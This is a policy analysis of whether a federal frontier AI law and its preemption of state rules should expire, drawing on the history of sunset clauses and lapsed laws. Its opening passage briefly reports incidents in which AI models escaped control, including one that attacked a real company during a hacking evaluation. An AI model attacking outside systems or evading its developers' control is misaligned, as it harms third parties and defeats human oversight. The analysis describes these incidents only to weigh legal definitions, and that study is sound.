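The accounts of these events describe no deaths or injuries, so most of California's definition does not apply. A model that attacked a real company because someone set up a test incorrectly may not have deceived anyone either.

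The exemptions for testing made sense in 2025 because researchers often deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it. They work less well when a test affects the outside world. Ball's exemption is broad enough to excuse deception in the July attack, which began during an evaluation. California's longer, more precise wording works better here because it exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

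The FRONTIER Act's text is dated July 22, within two weeks of the attack. It defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading control" of its developer or user (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers would therefore have to plan for escapes, but the definition alone would not require them to report a small one.

The 10^26 threshold caused none of these problems. The drafters knew that models might escape control but expected the first cases to look different. A simpler test, such as whether a model reached an outside system without its developer's permission, would probably have covered all three events.

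An expiry date would not have fixed the wording in time. The July attack came less than ten months after SB 53 became law. If the law had been set to expire three years after it took effect in January 2026, legislators could have waited until late 2028 to revise it.

### Returning power to the states

Ball also makes the clearest case for preemption that expires. His post *Be It Enacted*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a bill that would bar states for three years from imposing certain new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would then end automatically, while the bill's other provisions would stay in force.

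Ball wants to give people time to decide what AI rules they need. Bullock supports a time limit because he thinks governments learn by trying rules out, and *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) uses electricity as an example. Cities regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales. Nobody could have worked out that division of power when electric light was new. Bullock thinks two years of preemption might work for AI, but even three may be too long, since ChatGPT had not come out three years before he was writing.

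He also warns that preemption can make Congress less likely to act. Companies that want relief from state laws have an incentive to accept federal safety rules in exchange, but they lose it if Congress blocks the state laws first. An expiry date restores some of that incentive, mainly as the date approaches.

Getting the power back would help only if states used it. Fiefia proposed a Utah law requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, withdrew it earlier in 2026, and plans to reintroduce it. But Keith reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and Bullock doubts that any state could run a complex audit system as well as federal agencies could. States are therefore a useful backup for frontier safety, but probably can't fully replace the federal government.

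The fourth claim also assumes that Congress will do nothing. The Center for American Progress notes that supporters of AI preemption often cite the 1998 ban on internet taxes. Congress made that ban permanent, so the states never regained the power to impose those taxes.

### The cost of a lapse

In the invented cost comparison, the break-even point for a year without a needed law was 175 units of expected harm ($175 million if each unit is $1 million). The table shows how much a law would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to reach that point.

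| Cost of the disaster | Cut in its yearly chance at which a permanent law becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17.5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.175 percentage points |
| $16 trillion | About 0.001 percentage points |

The state laws treat property losses as catastrophic starting at a billion dollars. It is hard to believe that a disclosure law could reduce the yearly chance of a loss of that size by 17.5 percentage points, so on these numbers the expiring law is better. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model could help someone start a pandemic that costly, a permanent law would be worth having even if it prevented only one every 90,000 years or so.

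People who worry about overregulation can reply that the invented comparison makes outdated laws too cheap. It assumed that an obsolete law costs 10 a year. If it costs *C* a year instead, and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even point for expected harm is

H = 20*C* − 25.

An obsolete law that cost the economy $1 billion a year would raise the break-even point from $175 million to about $20 billion. The permanent law would then have to prevent a $16 trillion disaster about once every 800 years, which is still a small reduction in risk but no longer a trivial one.

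The dispute therefore depends on how much the law reduces the risk of a catastrophe, as well as on how terrible one would be. If companies can comply by publishing vague documents, the law may reduce the risk so little that letting it lapse would do almost no harm, however bad a catastrophe would be.

A lapse would do more harm if AI is becoming more dangerous. If the harm that a law would prevent doubles every year, starting at 1 unit, the law would prevent 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units over a three-year term. A lapse in the fourth year would allow 8 units, more than the law had prevented in its whole term. This result depends on the assumed doubling, but Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious national security implications within ten years and possibly within two.

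Some protection would continue during a lapse. Ball points out that most frontier developers already write safety frameworks, and they might keep doing so. The government could also fall back on other powers. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for AI, and that the company had no due process. A lapse could lead to more decisions like this, so developers also have reason to fear one.

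### Bargaining power at renewal

AI companies could have more political influence when a law comes up for renewal than they had when it passed. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to roughly $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $0.7 million to a little over $3 million. These amounts are modest for companies of their size, but much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025.

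The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company that already complies with a federal law might prefer renewing it to dealing with the states again, and could use its influence to weaken the law's duties at renewal instead of letting it expire.

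Public opinion could have the opposite effect. In a 2026 Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

Renewal would also depend on recent events. Bullock attributes a sudden change of attitude in the Trump administration to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A frightening incident in the last year of a law's term would make renewal easier. If nothing went wrong that year, perhaps because the law was working, its supporters would find it harder to argue for renewal.

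### Changing what expires

One way to address the danger of a lapse is to let the preemption expire but keep the safety duties, as Ball's bill would do. If Congress deadlocked after three years, federal transparency rules would continue and the states could act again.

This is a substantial change to the original proposal because the safety law would no longer expire, which would also remove the deadline that was supposed to make Congress revise an outdated definition. Ball partly makes up for this by defining large frontier developers by their spending, with a threshold of $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. His test would cover a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but would be exempt from the heavier duties under California's revenue test because it doesn't plan to sell a product until it has built superintelligence.

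The other reply is to keep the expiry date but make the rules stricter, instead of letting them lapse, if Congress fails to act by that date. Developers would then have a reason to seek renewal, and a deadlock would not leave the public unprotected.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed something similar for companies. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters that come up for renewal every ten years, and those worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress. A company whose charter wasn't renewed would presumably lose its right to operate.

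If the law defaulted to stricter rules when it expired, people who prefer those rules could get them by blocking renewal. Forty-one senators could then impose rules that would never have won a majority.

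## What legislatures do when a law comes up for renewal

When a law comes up for renewal, a legislature can review whether it worked and rewrite the parts that didn't, or it can change only the expiry date. Legislatures have done both, but the case for expiring AI laws depends on them rewriting the parts that didn't work.

### What a second vote can add

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes the main scholarly case for expiring laws. He argues that a legislature facing a new risk is likely to get its first law wrong, so a second vote a few years later gives it a better chance of choosing well. Venture capitalists similarly fund young companies in stages and can stop at each one. If the first law is right, the second vote mostly takes up time and gives opponents a chance to end it.

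New risks also frighten people, and after a vivid disaster voters may overestimate the chance of another and demand strong laws at once. Gersen doubts that politicians can resist this pressure and isn't sure they should. He would let them act quickly but put off the long-term commitment until people have calmed down.

He expects lobbyists to be more honest under expiring laws, too. Companies often know more about their products than legislators do. A company that will need the same legislators' help again in three years has a reason not to mislead them now.

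An expiry date also lets today's majority put a subject on a later legislature's agenda. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate in public whether to keep an army. In a 1992 study that Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs.

Gersen finds no general pattern in what happens at renewal, and he concedes that legislators may ignore what they could have learned. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers, and at one point made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it also rewrote the Superfund law on toxic waste when it renewed it in 1986, and it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992.

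A temporary law can distort the evidence of how well it works. If companies expect a costly rule to expire, they may do as little as possible to comply, and the rule will look less effective than a permanent one would have been. Legislators would then be tempted to drop a rule they ought to keep. For frontier AI, this problem would be most serious for rules that require expensive security measures.

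### Deadlines as a source of income

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) gives a much less flattering account, based mainly on expiring tax breaks. There were fewer than two dozen of these in the early 1990s, but a congressional list from 2010 had 251.

In Kysar's account, legislators use the deadlines to extract campaign contributions and other support. They can also threaten to repeal a permanent tax break, but letting a temporary one expire is much easier, so that threat is more believable. Limits on campaign contributions strengthen the incentive, because a legislator who can't collect ten years' worth of contributions from a company at once can collect some at every renewal.

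Lobbyists benefit as well. One said that with temporary tax provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage." When a staffer asked a member of Congress why the tax breaks weren't permanent, the member answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" These are anecdotes, but the tax credit for research fits them. Congress had been renewing it for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent. Senate Republicans wrote to ask for an extension and improvement instead. Congress made the credit permanent in 2015.

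Kysar also doubts that expiring laws make lobbyists more honest, because frequent contact can lead legislators to serve a lobby regardless of the information it provides. She does not accept that people generally overreact to new risks. American lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. She points out that Congress can correct permanent laws, as it did in 2008 when it removed a statutory travel ban on foreigners with HIV. The example is less reassuring than she intends, because the correction came 15 years after Congress passed the ban.

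She concludes that there should be a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one against those that respond to emergencies or serve as experiments. A first federal law on frontier AI could reasonably count as an experiment if somebody measured the results.

Expiring tax breaks also differ from safety duties in who wants them renewed. A company will pay to keep a tax credit, but it has little reason to pay to have an audit requirement extended for another three years. It might, however, pay a good deal to keep Congress's preemption of state laws. Kysar's account therefore applies more directly to the preemption in the June draft than to its safety duties.

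### What happens if nobody renews

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law review article that models the renewal process, argues that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable. That policy is whatever law applies once the temporary one ends. Both earlier accounts focus instead on the expiring law.

Suppose we score laws for strictness from 0 to 10. The expiring law scores 6, and the law that would apply if it lapsed scores 2. One senator has the deciding vote and prefers whichever law is closer to her own position.

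If her position is 5, she will renew the law, because 6 is closer than 2. She will renew it even if it worked badly, unless the bad results change her position. If her position is 3, she will vote against the law however well it worked. But she would accept anything up to 4, which is as close to her position as 2 is, so the law's supporters could save a weaker version.

In this example, the rules that would apply if the law expired always matter, while evidence matters only if it changes the senator's position. Under the June draft, state regulation would have applied, so a senator who disliked a mixture of state rules might renew federal duties that she would otherwise have let expire.

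### The record of state sunset reviews

American states have run the largest test of scheduled renewal. Colorado adopted the first sunset law in 1976, and most other states followed. Typically, a state agency or licensing board has to justify itself every four to twelve years. Auditors or legislative staff interview its members, look at its finances and the complaints it has handled, and recommend whether to keep it. By 2014 five states had repealed their sunset laws. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work and that people saw few clear benefits.

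In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. They also looked at what happened in a small sample of reports, though they call the sample nonscientific. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission publishes the state's totals in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*.

| Record | Ended | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 11 states, 505 reviews | 21% | 79% |
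| The same states without Ohio, 231 reviews | 11% | 89% |
| Texas since 1977, 603 reviews | 7% abolished outright; 9% abolished, with their work transferred or merged | 84% |
| Small sample, 15 reports | 2 | 7 with significant changes or recommendations; 5 without; 1 decision deferred |

Ohio raises the overall figure because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, legislatures kept about nine in ten of the bodies they reviewed. Only the small sample of fifteen reports separates renewals with changes from renewals without them. Nearly half of those reports covered renewals with changes, and a third covered renewals without changes, but the sample is too small for a national estimate.

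Regulation can continue even when the board responsible for it is counted as "ended". A 2002 review in Maryland found that the state should keep regulating electrolysis (permanent hair removal) but had too few practitioners to justify a separate board. The state abolished the board and gave its work to a committee under the Board of Nursing.

Texas provides better evidence that reviews lead to change. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), the legislature passed all 15 of the commission's bills in 2023. The bills covered 21 bodies and required 159 changes. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations.

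Texas gets these results with a permanent staff that does the research and prepares recommendations before the legislature votes. The threat of abolition may be less important, because nine of the 12 bodies that the Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed in the 2024–25 cycle were not subject to abolition.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, argues that special interests use sunset bills, which legislators feel they must pass, to make government larger. It proposes repealing the "must pass" provision and having the commission concentrate on abolishing agencies. This resembles Kysar's complaint about tax breaks, although the foundation wants more programs to expire.

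The evidence on savings is mixed. A Nevada study found that Texas had saved about $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews, but a 2009 dissertation found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all 50 states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, but this doesn't show that legislatures removed the right rules.

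The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a newer study that compares changes from 1963 to 2022 in states that adopted sunset provisions with changes in states that hadn't. One of the study's authors works for Cicero. The Archbridge Institute's summary concludes that sunsets work best when legislators might let something expire, and that otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines."

These figures are an imperfect guide to frontier AI because most of them concern agencies and licensing boards. People in a licensed trade often want to keep their board because it can protect them from new competitors, so an organized group supports its renewal. The organized group affected by frontier AI duties would be the companies that have to carry them out.

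Baugus and Bose also think sunset reviews mainly help part-time legislatures gain influence over state agencies, according to the Mercatus Center's summary of their work. A legislature can gain that influence without learning whether a rule reduces accidents.

### Expiry dates on ordinary rules

Some German states have come closer to testing expiry dates on rules themselves. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* reports that they set a general five-year limit on both laws and regulations, while Texas sets a 12-year limit on agencies. *Sunset Legislation als Instrument der besseren Rechtsetzung* (Veit and Jantz, 2011) compares experience with sunset legislation in Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States.

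If a state had 1,000 laws and regulations and all had five-year terms, about 200 would come due every year, and officials would have little time for most of them. A legislature that put an expiry date on only one narrow AI law could give it far more attention, which is a good practical reason to combine narrow scope with expiry.

American federal agencies have reviewed many regulations that were not set to expire. Frazier cites two studies of these reviews, with very different results. One found that nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations from 2001 to 2006 and changed few of them. The other, a 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, found that they had revised, clarified or eliminated regulatory text in 90 percent of cases.

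Frazier takes the second figure as a sign that legislators also get many statutes wrong. But the 90 percent includes clarifications, which may be minor, and agencies had some choice about which rules to review. The Government Accountability Office, which did the earlier study, found that mandatory reviews usually led to no change and that agencies were more likely to act after reviews they had chosen to do. This is discouraging for sunset clauses, which make reviews mandatory. But an agency could finish a mandatory review and leave the rule in force, whereas a legislature has to pass something to keep an expiring law.

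### Satellite television: a law that Congress kept updating

In 1988 Congress gave satellite companies a copyright licence that let them pay a set fee to carry distant television stations, instead of getting permission from the owner of every program. The licence covered service to homes that couldn't get a network's signal with an ordinary rooftop antenna, and the customers were mostly rural families with very large dishes. Congress set the licence to expire after 1994 because it expected the market to change. It then renewed the licence five times before making it permanent.

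| Year | Main changes | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Arbitrators would set fees at market value; satellite companies had to prove that a home qualified | 1999 |
| 1999 | A separate, permanent licence for carrying local stations in their own area; lower fees for distant ones | 2004 |
| 2004 | Rules for digital signals; fewer distant stations where local ones were available | 2009 |
| 2010 | A new test of which homes qualified, after broadcasters had switched from analog to digital | 2014 |
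| 2014 | Few changes to the licence itself; new rules on negotiations between stations and satellite companies | 2019 |
| 2019 | Licence limited to vehicles such as trucks and motor homes, and to areas without a full set of network stations | None |

By 1999, small dishes had made satellite television popular in cities and suburbs, and many customers wanted their own local stations. The 1988 law covered only homes out of range of a network's signal, so Congress used the 1999 renewal to add a licence for local stations.

 

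Congress mostly kept the law up to date, although not always on time. It passed several short extensions before it finished the 2010 version. By 2019 far fewer homes used the licence, and the Copyright Office had recommended letting it expire, but Congress kept a small part of it.

At every renewal, satellite companies wanted their customers to keep their channels, and broadcasters wanted to protect local stations and get better fees. Each side could block a version it disliked and understood the technology well enough to explain what was out of date. The deadlines helped, but they did so in a dispute between two organized industries with lobbyists.

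### Plastic guns: a law that Congress left alone

Congress passed the Undetectable Firearms Act in 1988, when people worried that manufacturers would soon make plastic guns that airport metal detectors couldn't find. The law banned any gun that was harder to detect than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. It was due to expire after ten years, and Congress renewed it in 1998 and 2003.

In May 2013, seven months before the next expiry date, a Texas group called Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. The design included a steel block to satisfy the law, but the gun would fire without the block, and a metal detector might then miss the gun.

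An expiry date should bring this kind of change to a legislature's attention, and this one did. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York proposed requiring metal in a part that the gun needed to work, but Republican senators objected. On December 9, 2013, the day the law was due to expire, the Senate approved a House bill that replaced "25 years" with "35 years" and changed nothing else. In 2024, Congress extended the law to 2031, still without closing the gap.

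The law still banned the Liberator without its steel block, but Congress failed to require a design that made the ban harder to evade. This was because senators who wanted a stronger law also preferred the old law to no law, which let their opponents offer them only the old text on the last day.

A frontier AI law could easily end up in the same position. Suppose developers had learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and safety advocates wanted a lower threshold. If the industry's allies in Congress offered a three-year extension with no changes on the last day before the law expired, the advocates would probably take it.

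### Utah's one-year AI law

Utah has already renewed an expiring AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire a year later. The law required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses had to say so if a customer asked. The law also set up a state office that could temporarily relax rules for companies testing new AI products.

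In early 2025 the legislature extended the expiry date to July 1, 2027, and passed a separate bill that narrowed the disclosure duties. Licensed professionals now have to disclose without being asked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive data and advice on medical, legal or financial decisions. Other businesses have to disclose only when clearly asked. A company also cannot be penalized for failing to disclose if its AI system identifies itself at the start of a conversation and throughout.

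Utah's legislature made real changes to its AI law and renewed it before the deadline, which shows that a state can do both on schedule, at least when the changes make it easier for companies to comply. But legislators voted after less than a year of experience with the law, which is very little time to learn how disclosure affects customers. They could also have narrowed the law if it had been permanent, as Colorado's legislature did when it replaced its own AI law.

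### Renewal after a crisis has passed

The dispute most relevant to frontier AI comes from financial regulation. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano criticized Congress's response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, within weeks of WorldCom's collapse. Romano compared the act's main corporate governance rules with existing research and found little reason to think they would work. For example, the act barred accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audited, but most studies had found no link between those services and worse audits.

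Romano argues that legislators in a crisis have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared. The resulting law is hard to repeal. She later recommended that major financial laws expire after several years, so that Congress would have to reconsider them with better information and less public anger.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial companies usually defeat reform because they are few, rich and well organized, while millions of investors each have too little at stake to fight back. A crisis briefly changes this by making the public pay attention. If Congress doesn't pass reforms then, it probably won't pass them at all. Once attention fades, the industry starts to weaken the new rules, so an expiry date would force a renewal vote when the industry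 is strongest.

Later events support Coffee's account of the politics. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had no general expiry date, but in 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed. The industry's allies needed 60 votes in the Senate to pass the 2018 changes. If Dodd-Frank had been expiring, 41 senators could have blocked its renewal.

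Romano can point to cases where Congress did improve a temporary law. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Gersen uses as a case study, committed the federal government for three years to sharing insurers' losses from terrorism. Congress has renewed it four times and made private insurers bear more of the risk. But the organized interests in this case, insurers and property owners, wanted the program to continue.

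In most of these cases, renewal worked best when an organized group would have lost something if the law expired, as satellite companies and insurers would have. Frontier safety duties protect a large, scattered public and burden a few companies, so Coffee has the better argument about them. But the evidence is thin. Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) noted that few empirical studies had examined temporary legislation in practice, and only a small part of that record concerns expiring laws that protect the public from a concentrated industry.

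Romano's remedy would be more promising if a permanent staff prepared the renewal bill, as in Texas, and if the companies would also lose something when the law expired. The June draft met the second condition by ending preemption on the same date as the duties.

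## What happened when expiring safety laws lapsed

Congress let two American security laws lapse in 2023 and 2025, even though companies had something to lose. An older American law on exports and a European rule on scanning private messages have also lapsed. The lapses lasted from a few days to 17 years. The harm depended less on how long a lapse lasted than on whether companies or officials could carry on without the law.

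### Chemical plants: the inspections never came back

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, and it kept renewing that power for almost 17 years. The program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, aimed to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing them up on site. Any site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it to the government. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided which sites were high-risk, and their owners had to write a security plan, follow it and let inspectors in. CISA also checked people with access to the most dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist.

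On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the chemical security program again. With days left before it expired, supporters in the Senate asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the program's authority expired that week. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that CISA can no longer inspect plants or require them to report their chemicals or follow security plans. CISA encourages plants to keep their protections and offers voluntary advice through a service called ChemLock.

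CISA estimated that the lapse of the US chemical anti-terrorism program had stopped 160 inspections and 9,000 watchlist checks a month, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a blog about the program. By late January 2024, about 54,000 people had gone unchecked (ICIS, *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, 2024). CISA thought it would probably have found at least one person with possible terrorist ties among them, since its checks had found more than ten over the years (Chemistry World, *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*). It also estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months of the lapse (Industrial Cyber, *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*).

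These figures come from an agency that wanted its powers back, and they count missed checks, not attacks or thefts. The 54,000 figure is 9,000 a month multiplied by six months. At the same monthly rates, the totals by the end of November 2026 would be about 360,000 missed watchlist checks and 6,400 missed inspections.

Nobody can say how well the plants have kept up their security, because the inspections that would have revealed any cuts ended on the same day as the security requirements. To comply with the program, the plants had improved their security by nearly 60 percent on average, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. Some improvements, such as fences, would last without the law, but guards and training are yearly expenses that plants could cut.

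Two industry trade associations immediately asked Congress to restore the program. Chemical Facility Security News attributes the industry's support partly to CISA's willingness to adapt its requirements to each plant. Companies could run most of the security measures themselves, but they had no access to the watchlist. The Government Accountability Office considers checking the watchlist a job only the government can do and sees substantial risks in losing that check, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

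Congress does not appear to have restored the program more than three years after it lapsed. ICIS warned early on that losing funding would disperse the program's staff and make a restart much harder.

### Cyber warnings: a popular law on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they warn the government or each other about hacking threats, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It imposes no safety duties on companies. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures with private organizations in 2020, 40 times as many as in 2017, according to *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025).

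The act had a ten-year term. Since that ran out, Congress has extended it for only a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expires, hours before a government shutdown begins |
| November 12, 2025 | The bill that ends the shutdown extends it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending law extends it to September 30, 2026 |
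| Late September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extends it through December 11, 2026 |

The act first lapsed mainly because the House had put its extension in a funding bill that stalled in the Senate over other matters. Senator Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has been a separate obstacle to a longer renewal because he wants changes to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

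Companies could still share warnings during the lapse. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that companies lost the act's protection for anything new they shared but kept it for what they had shared before the expiry date. The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026).

The February extension also applied retroactively from September 30, 2025 (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), so a company that had shared a warning in October was protected after all. But a cautious lawyer advising the company in October could not have counted on that, and retroactive protection could not recover the warnings that companies had decided not to send.

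The short extensions also make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act and plan around it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). In July 2026, industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, because it depends on the act's protections.

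Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep a ten-year extension of the act that the House had put in the annual defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House text would also update the act, for example by adding a definition of AI. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the defense bill. In early December, congressional leaders were discussing another stopgap funding bill that would run into late March (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026)). If the stopgap includes the act, it will be the act's fourth extension in 13 months.

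### Export controls: 17 years on emergency powers

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licenses for exports with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Congress allowed the act to expire several times. The two longest lapses ran from August 1994 to November 2000 and from August 2001 to August 2018, when Congress passed the permanent Export Control Reform Act.

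Legislators disagreed about the controls themselves. Exporters and their allies in Congress thought the rules cost American companies sales that foreign rivals would make anyway, while other members feared that looser rules would help hostile countries build weapons. In September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a new law, but the House never passed it.

The controls continued because presidents could use another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Clinton in 1994 and President George W. Bush in 2001 each declared an emergency, citing the expiry of the export act, and ordered the existing regulations to stay in force. Presidents then extended the 2001 emergency every year until 2018.

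The emergency law preserved the licensing system, the lists of controlled goods and the Commerce Department's ability to update them. Penalties weakened the most. Under the expired act, a civil fine for breaking a national security control could reach $100,000. Under the emergency law, the limit was about a tenth of that until Congress raised it in 2006 and again in 2007. Commerce Department agents also lost their statutory power to carry guns and make arrests, so the U.S. Marshals Service had to deputize them.

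The lapse led to lawsuits over what else had expired. The act kept license applications confidential, and a newspaper publisher and a research group each sued for records, arguing that the confidentiality rule had lapsed. The government won both cases on appeal, in 2001 and 2003, but only after years of litigation.

The emergency powers made the lapse much less harmful but also made it easier for Congress to let it drag on. Licenses were still going out, so no company or agency faced a crisis that would have forced a vote. An expiry date puts little pressure on a legislature if the president can keep the old rules running. The computing-speed measure for supercomputers became obsolete during these years.

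### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

EU privacy law limits when companies can monitor private messages without users' consent. On December 21, 2020, a change in a legal definition brought web email and messaging apps under that restriction. Several companies had been scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse and reporting what they found, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption to let them continue until a permanent law was ready. In 2024, with that law still under negotiation, the EU extended the exemption to April 3, 2026.

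The Commission proposed extending the exemption again, to April 2028. Parliament preferred to extend it to August 2027 and narrow the scanning, allowing searches for previously unknown images only after a specific report (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*). Talks with the member states failed in mid-March. On March 26 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026)), and the exemption expired on schedule.

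The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. It was unclear whether this was legal. The Commission thought scanning was now forbidden, according to Kurier's *Nach gescheiterter Verlängerung*, while the companies relied on other EU rules and their own terms of service.

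A similar gap had lasted from December 2020 until the first exemption. During that gap, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 percent, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects these reports in the United States. Facebook, a very large source of reports, had stopped scanning private messages in Europe. Its parent company, Meta, kept scanning in 2026.

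The second fall appears to have been smaller, at least in Germany. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the news site netzpolitik.org published figures from Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA. Tips from NCMEC fell 27 percent, from an average of about 20,400 a month in January to March 2026 to about 15,000 in April and May. The April and May average was 18 percent below the monthly average for 2025. Tips that police considered relevant to a crime fell by about 30 percent from the first three months of the year.

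BKA president Holger Münch told *Tagesspiegel* that tips had fallen noticeably after the exemption ended (*Niedersachsen wirbt für Alternative zu Chatkontrolle*). But in late June the agency told netzpolitik.org that monthly totals often vary a good deal and that it could not yet link the drop to the end of the exemption. Tips had already fallen by 12 percent between February and March, before the exemption ended. Two months of data from one country are not enough to establish whether its end caused the later drop.

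People also disagree about whether getting fewer tips is harmful. Opponents of scanning think the lapse restored a privacy protection, and about 40 percent of the tips the BKA received concerned nothing criminal. The police think each missing tip could mean an abuser they failed to find.

The lapse ended through an unusual procedure. In March, a simple majority of those voting had been enough to reject the extension. In July, the member states sent Parliament their own text for a second reading, where rejection required an absolute majority of 360 out of 719 members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament approves e-privacy exemption for child-abuse investigations*. Opponents fell short, but Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. France considered that exclusion far too broad but accepted it so that reports could resume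 without delay, according to its statement in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The new exemption took effect on July 31, almost 17 weeks after the old one expired, and runs until April 3, 2028.

### What filled each gap

| Law | Length of lapse | Obstacle to renewal | What carried on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant security | Since July 2023 | One senator blocked a quick vote | Voluntary security measures, but no inspections or watchlist checks | No sign of renewal |
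| Cyber information sharing | Six weeks, then a few days | Funding disputes; one senator's objections to a long renewal | Apparently most of the sharing, with less legal protection | Backdated renewal, then another short extension |
| Export controls | 1994–2000 and 2001–2018 | Disagreement about the controls | Nearly all the controls, under emergency powers | Permanent law in 2018 |
| EU message scanning | 17 weeks | Disagreement about privacy | Scanning by four large companies, on uncertain legal grounds | Narrower exemption until 2028 |

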